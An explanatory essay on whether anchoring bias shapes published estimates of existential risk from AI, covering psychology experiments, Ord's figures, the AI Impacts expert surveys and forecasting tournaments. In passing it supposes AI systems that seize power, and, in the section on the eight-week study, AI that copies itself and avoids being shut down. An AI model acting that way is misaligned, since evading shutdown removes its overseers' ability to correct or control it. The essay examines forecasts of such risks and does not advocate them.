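# Anchoring in estimates of existential risk from AI

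## What anchoring is and why estimates of AI risk may be open to it

Anchoring is a bias in which a number that a person already has in mind pulls a later estimate towards it by more than the number is worth as evidence. Psychologists have studied the effect for about half a century, mostly with questions that have known answers, such as the length of a river or the height of a tower. It may also affect estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity or do something about as bad, for which there is no known answer.

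People who work on AI use the term p(doom) for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent outcome. The exact outcome and the deadline vary by speaker. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten, among the best known, is for an existential catastrophe from AI within about a century. Ord's term covers both extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so it would include a world where people survive but live forever under a regime they cannot remove. That outcome would not count in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest that asked about extinction by 2100. The main wording in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which has a median answer of 5%, asks about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline. Someone could answer 10%, 2% and 15% to these three questions without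 contradiction.

Estimates of existential risk from AI are subjective probabilities. An insurer can estimate the yearly chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Decision theory instead defines a person's probability for an event by the bets on it that the person, suitably idealised, would accept, as *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) explains. This definition works for one-off events and rules out inconsistent sets of probabilities, but it does not determine which consistent set is right. One person can hold 0.1% and another 50% with equal consistency. The usual further check is calibration, which tests whether the events to which a forecaster gives 10% happen about one time in ten. That requires many settled questions, whereas P(doom) concerns a single question, and if the outcome is extinction, nobody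 will be left to check the forecasts.

### The wheel of fortune

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from the same 1974 article. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate various percentages, including the share of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether that number was higher or lower than the true share, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

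Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) later put the measurement of such effects on a regular footing, and researchers now often report an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the United Nations question, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36, so the answers moved a little over a third as far as the anchors did. An index of 0 would mean that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean that the answers moved as far as the anchors.

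A second version of the index uses a control group that sees no anchor. In *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China*, it is the difference between the anchored group's median and the control median, divided by the difference between the anchor and the control median. This measures the effects of the high and low anchors separately. In the 1995 study, the median estimate of one distance was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 with a low anchor, and 1,500 with a high anchor, so both anchors affected the estimates. A comparable control group for p(doom) would be hard to find among AI researchers, since most of them have probably heard someone else's estimate.

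### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. In a later version of this explanation, people stop at the first value that seems plausible, so they end up near the edge of the plausible range closest to the anchor. People can also produce the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and gave a median answer of 512. Another group saw the same numbers in descending order and gave a median answer of 2,250. Both groups presumably multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated, and both fell far short of the correct answer, 40,320.

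If adjusting away from an anchor takes time, people in a hurry should end up closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies (they fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data) with a total of 898 people. In one study, participants under time pressure took about 4 seconds per answer and the others about 10, but the anchoring effect was no larger in the hurried group. Pooled across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

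*Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) introduced a rival account, selective accessibility, which attributes the effect to memory. To decide whether a quantity is above or below the anchor, people recall information consistent with the anchor, and this information still comes to mind easily when they make their own estimate. A person asked whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is more or less than 50% would think of ways it could happen, and then answer with those scenarios fresh in mind.

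The third account is scale distortion, in which the anchor changes how large other numbers seem. Next to 50%, 5% looks small, so a person who would otherwise have answered 5% gives a higher number, even though their sense of the danger has not changed. The distinction between this account and selective recall matters in practice for p(doom), because selective recall would change what people believe about AI, at least for a while, whereas scale distortion would change only the number they report.

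*Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) tested the third account. In the experiment, 512 people used a kind of slot machine to generate thirteen random numbers from 1 to 1,000, and compared each with the size in metres of a different object, such as the Eiffel Tower. They estimated the sizes only after making all thirteen comparisons. Twelve other questions on the same scale therefore separated each anchor from its estimate, which should have removed any momentary distortion. Going from the lowest anchor to the highest still raised estimates by about 234 metres, roughly an index of 0.23, while the answer given just before had little influence. Bahník considers this easily compatible with selective recall and possibly with adjustment.

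Other evidence counts against selective recall, which Röseler and colleagues regard as falsified by earlier work. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found a pattern that fits selective recall less well than it fits adjustment, or accounts based on noise in people's judgments. Röseler and colleagues reject the current adjustment model too, but they would keep a revised one in which people move back and forth instead of steadily away from the anchor. So some form of adjustment has the best support at present, though nobody has yet shown which.

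### How well the effect replicates

The anchoring effect is better established than its explanations. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 effect sizes and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. It stayed large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The Many Labs project, which repeated 13 well-known psychology experiments with about 5,000 people, also reproduced anchoring. But the essay *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* points out that the raw gaps between groups were smaller there than in the 1995 original. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

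The evidence for anchoring is weaker for random numbers, even though they made the effect famous. Schley and Weingarten found reduced or null effects for random numbers and for numbers that just happen to be nearby. The essay describes two attempts to shift people's selling prices by rolling dice in front of them, and neither found an effect. Bahník's slot machine study did find a clear effect, so the question is still open.

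For p(doom) this weakness may not matter much, because the figures in circulation come from people who have thought about the subject rather than from chance, and the metastudy found that anchors have more pull when they carry more information about the answer. But this creates a worse problem, because a reader who moves towards an informed figure may simply be learning from it. The essay argues more generally that much of what experimenters call anchoring could be reasonable updating, since in ordinary life a person who asks whether something is more or less than 40 million years old has usually picked the number for a reason. Any movement towards the wheel of fortune's number was an error because that number was uninformative, whereas there is no agreed way to say how much information a published p(doom) carries, so showing that estimates move towards it is not enough to show anchoring.

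### Noisy judgments move further

One reason to expect large anchoring effects in estimates of AI risk is that noise, meaning how wide a range of answers seems plausible, can amplify anchoring. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (Lee and Morewedge, 2021) separates this noise from bias, the tendency to lean towards the anchor. Lee and Morewedge varied noise by changing the size of the quantity to be judged, because perception gets less precise as quantities grow. Most people can tell 5 dots from 6 at a glance, for example, but hardly anyone can tell 50 from 51. Across 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, on judgments such as dot counts and the prices of hotels and donuts, anchoring effects grew with size. Noise amplified the existing bias but did not produce an anchoring effect by itself.

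The stopping rule described above helps show why. If someone thinks a donut could plausibly cost anywhere from one to two dollars, an anchor can move their answer from one end of that range to the other, which at most doubles it. If someone finds every p(doom) from 0.1% to 30% defensible, which is not unusual, the same bias can change their answer by a factor of 300.

This is an inference from experiments with dots and donuts, as Lee and Morewedge did not test probabilities. It fits with other findings. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a question showed less anchoring, and in the 1995 data the anchors had a very large effect on guesses about the number of babies born per day and a small one on guesses about the distance from San Francisco to New York. But a sensible person would behave in much the same way, giving more weight to someone else's number when they had little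 to go on themselves. One would therefore expect a big shift in p(doom) from strong bias, from ordinary bias combined with a lot of noise, or from a sensible response to ignorance.

### Why small probabilities need a different scale

The size of a shift also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Estimates of 5% and 1% differ by 4 percentage points, or a factor of 5, while estimates of 1% and 0.0001% differ by less than 1 percentage point but by a factor of 10,000. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths and a 0.0001% chance means 8,000, and few people would treat those two risks alike.

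On a logarithmic scale, each factor of ten, or order of magnitude, takes up the same space. But probabilities near certainty, such as 99% and 99.99%, almost coincide on it, so statisticians often use log-odds instead, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). In base ten, the log-odds are 0 for 50%, about −2 for 1%, about −4 for 0.01% and about +2 for 99%.

The choice of scale can determine whether anchoring shows up at all. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), a study of anchoring in AI systems, uses an index that replaces every estimate and every anchor with its logarithm. In an invented example, one group sees an anchor of 10% and gives a median answer of 1%, while another sees 0.01% and gives 0.1%. The ordinary index is 0.9 ÷ 9.99, or 0.09, which suggests almost no anchoring. The logarithmic index is one third, because the anchors differ by three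 orders of magnitude and the answers by one. According to the foodborne disease study, taking logarithms alters the original data and distorts the results. That objection is fair for answers in the middle of the range, where percentage points work well enough, but percentage points hide most of the disagreement among answers that run from 10% down to one in a million.

### Where an anchor for p(doom) could come from

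The most obvious possible anchors are other people's estimates. Ord's one in ten and the 5% survey median are easy to remember, and newcomers to the subject may well see them before forming a view.

A person's own first figure can also be an anchor. The students who multiplied from left to right supplied their own anchor, and a forecaster who writes down 3% before reading the opposing arguments may do something similar. The experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) in the 2022 tournament barely changed their initial estimates. The first figure can also be the probability of a single step in an argument. Tversky and Kahneman used anchoring to explain why people overestimate the chance that all of a series of events will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. If this also applies to AI risk, people who start from the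 probability of one step will overestimate the risk when catastrophe requires every step, and underestimate it when any one of several would be enough.

The last candidate is the answer scale. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the odds were 9 to 1 that the truth lay on a given side. A second group saw those values and stated the odds. Without bias, the second group should also have given odds of 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1, perhaps because they had started from even odds. Neither method was accurate. Events to which the first group had in effect given a 10% probability happened 24% of the time, and events to which the second group gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time. Estimates of p(doom) can't be checked this way, and the gap between formats can be far wider. In one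 experiment with the public, asking for the X in "a 1-in-X chance" cut the median estimate by a factor of several hundred thousand.

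## Whether published figures pull later estimates towards them

Ord's estimate of one in ten comes from *The Precipice* (2020), which gives a rough probability of existential catastrophe from each major threat over the next hundred years. The figure is for "unaligned" AI, loosely meaning AI that doesn't share human values, and is the largest in the book's table. Ord gave pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. For AI, he started from the overall view of experts, which he took to be about an even chance that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive this century. A total risk of 1 in 10 then implies a risk of about 1 in 5 if such agents arrive.

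Ord wrote that each figure could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. Ord added that a sceptic who says 1 in 100 is not very far from Ord's own 1 in 10, because it doesn't take much evidence to get from one to the other. Moving from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 takes evidence that is about 11 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Even so, MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found a factor of 3 surprisingly confident for this subject. MichaelA also listed five kinds of AI catastrophe that "unaligned AI" might or might not cover, from a system that seizes power to one that faithfully serves a malicious owner, so two people who quote 1 in 10 may have different events in mind.

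The figure has hardly changed since. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that the race between large companies had made the outlook for AI worse, government interest had made it better, and the shift from game-playing agents to language models had had both good and bad effects. Ord gave no new number, explaining that the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had "moved that far". Rounding this way turns any best guess between about 3% and 32% into one in ten, so Ord's view could have changed a good deal without changing the figure. In July 2026 Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, which bears on how fast the danger might arrive but does not directly give a new probability.

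### The 5% median

The second figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to every author they could reach from six leading AI venues. They offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

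The survey approaches extinction in two ways. One question tells respondents to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Near the end, each respondent also gets one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. These are the medians, with a dash where the survey did not ask the question:

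| Outcome | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, "e.g. human extinction" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | – | 5% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | – | 10% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | – | – | 5% |

The answers behind these medians varied widely. On the first of the direct questions, the 2023 mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. The 10% median for extinction through losing control of AI is also odd, because it is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control is only one of the ways those advances could end in extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Respondents were assigned a wording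 at random, so the wording itself probably caused the difference, and no published figure is needed to explain it.

Newer results would help, but the 2024 survey still appears to be unpublished. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for more recent figures, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that they should be out soon. Meanwhile, the 5% figure has appeared elsewhere. According to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), it was the mean forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus in March 2026 for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause.

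### How one guess could become the moderate position

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal describes how one person's estimate might spread through a community. In the example, a prominent thinker writes a report on a new risk, mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life), and gives an offhand final estimate of 5%. A few other thinkers read the report and, when later asked for their own estimates, anchor on the 5% or defer to it, so they give similar figures. Everyone else in the community sees several smart people saying about 5% and decides to say much the same, which makes 5% the moderate position. If the first thinker had said 0.1%, titotal suggests, that might have become the norm instead.

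Borrowing an estimate does more damage as it is repeated, because readers can mistake the copies for independent judgments. If five people have taken their 5% from the same report, a newcomer who treats their estimates as independent counts one guess five times. This can happen even if nobody is biased, since each person may have had good reason to rely on an earlier estimate. It can also happen when the borrowing is open. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes its p(doom) values from a public list kept by the campaign group PauseAI and builds scenarios around them. That is legitimate, but a careless reader could mistake the scenarios for new estimates.

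titotal's phrase "anchor or defer" covers two different things, and only anchoring is a bias. An illustration with invented numbers may help. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% reads that Ord thinks it is 10%, and gives Ord's figure a weight of 0.3 and their own a weight of 0.7. In base-ten log-odds, 1% is −2.00 and 10% is −0.95, so the new estimate is

0.7 × (−2.00) + 0.3 × (−0.95) ≈ −1.68,

which is about 2%. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much Ord's figure is worth to that person as evidence. If it deserves a weight of 0.3, then 2% is the right answer. If it deserves only 0.1, the person should have stopped at about 1.3%, and the rest of the move is anchoring. And if it deserves 0.5, they should have gone up to about 3.2%, so they haven't listened enough. The move from 1% to 2% looks the same in all three cases.

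MichaelA reported that knowing Ord's numbers had shifted MichaelA's own views "quite significantly", because Ord is clearly intelligent and had thought about the subject for much longer. This deference may well have been reasonable. But MichaelA also warned that readers could anchor too strongly on the table, and asked people to share their "independent impressions", meaning what they would believe if they ignored everyone else's views. In the discussion below the post, MichaelA noted that later estimates might resemble Ord's because Ord was about right, or because people had anchored on the book or copied one another. Hardly anyone reports an independent impression next to their final estimate, so it is difficult to tell which of these explanations applies to published p(doom) figures.

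### What the survey record can show

The 2016 survey had a median of 5% four years before *The Precipice* came out, so the book cannot have produced that figure. Researchers' estimates also did not visibly move towards the book's 10% afterwards. On the one question that appears in all three surveys, the median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. An older source could have influenced both the book and the 2016 answers, such as the informal survey of extinction risks that Ord's institute at Oxford ran in 2008, but there is no evidence that many of the AI researchers who answered in 2016 had seen it.

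The 2023 respondents who had thought least about the subject also gave a median of 5%. They either couldn't remember thinking about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines or said the topic had come up in conversation a few times. They had presumably seen fewer published estimates than their colleagues, so if those estimates were holding the median at 5%, one would expect this group's answer to differ. The test isn't clean, because press coverage was heavy in 2023 and a single headline may be enough to anchor people with no settled view. Still, the result counts against the idea that 5% is a number insiders repeat to one another.

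Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, which is close to Ord's figure. They may have anchored on it. They may also have found the arguments convincing, or have thought about the subject because they were already worried, as Grace and colleagues point out. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, similarly found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. The same three explanations apply there, and neither survey's results can distinguish between them.

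The stability of the medians is weaker evidence for anchoring than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, and when many of them say 5%, opinion can shift quite a lot without moving the median. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, but the median didn't change. The medians were just as stable on other questions in the survey, even though those results were far less famous and few respondents can have had them in mind. The median chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines surpassing human workers was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the median chance of it within thirty years was 80% each time.

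Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and its rivals appeared, researchers moved their forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task from 2060 to 2047, while their median estimates of extinction risk did not change. Perhaps they were anchored to a familiar number. But the extinction questions asked in both years set no deadline, so researchers could have expected the same danger sooner without thinking it any more likely.

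Old answers could also have reached new respondents directly, because the invitations linked to earlier surveys. Grace plays down this possibility in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The 2022 invitation linked to a Google Scholar page that did not mention extinction risk. The 2023 invitation linked to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which was about timelines, and to a web page on the 2022 results that mentioned extinction risk only further down. A respondent who clicked and read far enough could have found the 5% figure, though probably not many did. The direct extinction questions in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) have an empty box and a percent sign, with no earlier result beside them.

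The 2023 survey also added four venues, whose authors were less likely to have taken the survey before. Where Grace and colleagues checked, however, authors from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample. Overall, the evidence makes it unlikely that Ord's book or the survey's own publicity created the 5% median. Earlier results may still have helped keep it at 5%, but the data are too coarse to tell.

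### What critics say about the survey

Published criticism of the AI Impacts survey is mostly about who answers it and how it frames the subject. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had declined to take part because many of the questions seemed to him to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. According to the article, AI Impacts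 also gets money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on AI risk.

Grace told the magazine that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. The FAQ covers possible selection bias in more detail. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of advanced AI, which limits how many AI safety specialists can be in the sample. The median is still 5% when everyone who had given the subject even moderate thought is excluded. In the journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues add that most groups responded at similar rates.

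These replies answer fairly well the charge that worried people were overrepresented among respondents. They answer less well another of Dietterich's complaints, that most respondents probably aren't doing a careful risk analysis. If he is right, their judgments are probably noisy, and so more open to anchoring. Possible anchors also became easier to find after the 2023 survey, which respondents answered in October of that year. Headlines about a 5% chance of extinction followed in January 2024, so the unpublished 2024 survey is the first whose respondents could have read them before answering. A median of 5% in that survey would therefore be weaker evidence of independent judgment than the same median in 2016.

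### The missing experiment

An experiment could test for anchoring directly by showing a published p(doom) to randomly chosen people and comparing their answers with those of people who hadn't seen it. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The 2022 forecasting tournament gave participants earlier estimates as background reading, but had no comparison group without them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closer, since it put an adapted ESPAI question to an audience at Harvard before and after an event on the subject. But without a randomly chosen group that stayed away, such a survey can't separate the effect of any number the audience heard from the effect of the arguments. The audience's median before the event was in the 40–60% range, which shows that the researchers' 5% doesn't keep everyone's estimates close to it. The survey attributes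 the result partly to the kind of people who attend such events, and partly to changes in the question and two more years of AI progress.

The 2023 ESPAI data may already allow a weaker test. A randomly chosen half of the respondents were asked when various AI milestones would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half were given dates and asked for the percentages. If incidental numbers influence estimates, the two halves might differ in their later answers about extinction. A difference would be hard to interpret, because the second half had just produced percentages of their own, and it wouldn't show whether a figure from a respected source influences estimates.

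A proper experiment would need a control group that sees no figure, and other groups that see either a low one or a high one. The experimenters could avoid deception by using real estimates, which range from effectively zero, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some participants would learn that the figure came from an expert, while others would watch a computer draw the same figure at random. Any movement towards the random number would be anchoring. To judge whether movement towards the expert's number was anchoring, the experimenters could first describe the expert and ask how much weight that person's opinion deserves, then reveal the estimate. Participants who then gave it more weight than they had said it deserved would be anchoring by their own standards.

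Each person should give only one estimate of the risk, since a first answer might anchor the second. Ideally, participants would not yet have heard a p(doom), or the question would be about a newer risk such as mirror bacteria. If answers typically vary by about one order of magnitude, a standard calculation gives roughly 160 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 1% to 2%. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the ESPAI's main extinction question, so a future round could assign a few hundred respondents to the experiment and still have enough others to continue the series.

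## Why experts and superforecasters kept their first estimates

Forecasters may also anchor on their own first estimates. The best record of how much such estimates change after debate comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. The superforecasters had shown their skill mostly on questions that resolve within two years, such as who would win a foreign election.

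Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's from the tournament. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to deal with each other's arguments. In the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this process, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

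Ezra Karger, a research director at FRI, described the payments in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash prizes. FRI could pay bonuses for accuracy only on the short-run questions, because the long-run ones extended as far as 2100. For the long-run questions, it paid people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Tetlock (2022) had proposed this method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for questions that can't be scored against the facts. Paying people to guess each other's answers might encourage them to stay near familiar numbers. But participants also stated their own beliefs separately, with no payment for those answers, and FRI's headline results mainly use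 those beliefs.

A reader of FRI's full report counted seven earlier estimates of AI risk in the background material: four of 5%, one of 1 in 10, one of "0 to 10%" and one of 0.05%. The list came with the question, so participants could probably read it before making their first forecast.

These are the final medians for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the rows about AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in the row's subject.

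| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about the same |

### How little they moved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Forecasts of extinction caused by AI were a partial exception. The AI experts' median fell from 6% in their first, private forecasts to 3% by the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the medians shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by less than a fifth in log-odds. The experts'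 final median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

Karger puts little weight on even this much convergence. It is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes the forecasts are independent, and the participants had spent months talking to each other. AI safety was also getting more attention at the time, which may have reassured some of the experts regardless of what their teammates said.

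Anchoring on a first answer would produce this kind of stability, but so would hearing no good new argument, in which case a person would be right to stay at 6%. The stability is therefore evidence of anchoring only if the discussion gave people reason to move further than they did.

If each group had trusted the other's judgement as much as its own, both would have ended at about 1.8%, which is halfway between 6% and 0.5% in log-odds. The experts moved a little over half of the way to this crude benchmark. The superforecasters moved slightly away from it, which counts somewhat against the anchoring explanation, because an anchor should make people adjust too little rather than in the wrong direction. But their move was small, and neither group was obliged to treat the other as its equal.

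Anchoring on a first answer also can't explain why the groups were so far apart in stage one, before anyone had given an answer in the tournament. But an FRI employee, commenting on the announcement, said that most of the experts already had considered views, so their private forecasts may have repeated numbers they settled on years earlier. FRI asked everyone for a forecast at the start, so it couldn't measure the effect of committing to a number. To do that, it would have had to randomly choose some participants to hear the arguments before writing anything down.

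### The same figures, very different answers

The published estimates did not bring the two groups' forecasts together either. Both groups had access to the same list, on which 5% was the most common figure, yet the experts' first median was close to 5% and the superforecasters' was a tenth of that. Karger recalled experts who based their forecasts on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that the book was only one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. They apparently gave such estimates different weight. The superforecasters might have gone even lower without the list.

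A well-known estimate could have discouraged higher answers rather than pulling all answers toward it. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others saw Ord's 10% and a similar estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as the "doomer" position and did not want to seem more extreme. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of their team had used the structure of Carlsmith's calculation with their own probabilities. Using the same structure could make people's answers more alike even if nobody copied the final number.

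The forecasts varied widely, however. In 2026 titotal plotted the tournament's raw data on a logarithmic scale. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty for 2100, but their estimates for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The superforecasters, whose median for 2100 was 0.38%, therefore differed from one another by far more than the eightfold gap between the two groups. Even if a published figure influenced all the forecasters, other influences could still have had a large effect.

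### Other reasons not to move

The two groups may have reasoned from different starting points. Forecasters who start from base rates find no human extinctions and a long history of overhyped technology, while those who start from arguments specific to AI consider what would happen if machines became much more capable than people. If this explains the gap, the groups should agree about risks with good historical records and disagree about risks without them. The results fit, since the groups agreed about natural extinction and disagreed about AI. Their agreement about natural extinction also rules out the simpler explanation that experts exaggerate every risk. The groups also disagreed about AI's effects on the economy. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

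Arguments about AI can't fully explain people's estimates, because those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may share a belief that civilisation is fragile, or they may just be pessimists. Karger thinks the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the lack of movement is puzzling if participants were weighing every clue impartially. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, with little risk of an embarrassing result in their lifetime. If so, people should give more extreme forecasts for the distant future than for the next few years, as the strongest believers in AI risk did. But someone who sincerely expects the danger to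 come from much more advanced systems would do the same. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a flat line and an exponential curve look much the same at the start.

The same believers also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. A sincere belief that the danger will come late doesn't explain this error as easily. It could come from confirmatory thinking, or from a kind of anchoring in which people start from their own number when they guess someone else's.

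Selection could account for part of the original gap. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. Selection could also have narrowed the gap. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them, and three superforecasters told Karger that they were staying out because they did not think the risks were real. But selection does little to explain why participants did not change their minds after months of arguing, unless the tournament mostly attracted people with fixed opinions.

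Drop-out is a bigger problem for measuring change. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median could have fallen from 6% to 3% without anyone revising a forecast. Or the people who left might have been the ones most willing to revise. Karger thinks they would not have changed their forecasts much, which is plausible, but nobody has their later forecasts.

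Participants also complained about the discussion. They had to divide their attention among 59 questions, replies in the comment threads could take more than a week, and most teammates were anonymous usernames. One said that only about a third of their team joined in. Another suspected that strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn. The design may have encouraged this by having experts and superforecasters work separately before bringing them together. FRI next tried a smaller, better organised discussion, which should have brought the groups closer if poor engagement was the main obstacle.

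### Eight weeks on AI alone

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change their minds and would usually be known by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

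The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. (The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.) Some of this change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

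Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding and lack of effort are poor explanations for the remaining gap. Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much of it either. The question whose answer would narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by about 1.2 points.

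The groups were much closer about the long run. Both thought that AI able to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking would probably arrive by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. They differed over timing, with the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future at 2045 and the sceptics' at 2450.

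The sceptics' estimate jumped from 0.12% to 30% when the question set a later deadline and counted more outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with their being stuck on a small number. FRI does describe them as "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, but it uses the word in a different sense. That assumption is a reason, good or bad, for a low estimate. Anchoring in the psychologists' sense would mean that the 0.1% figure itself pulled their estimates towards it.

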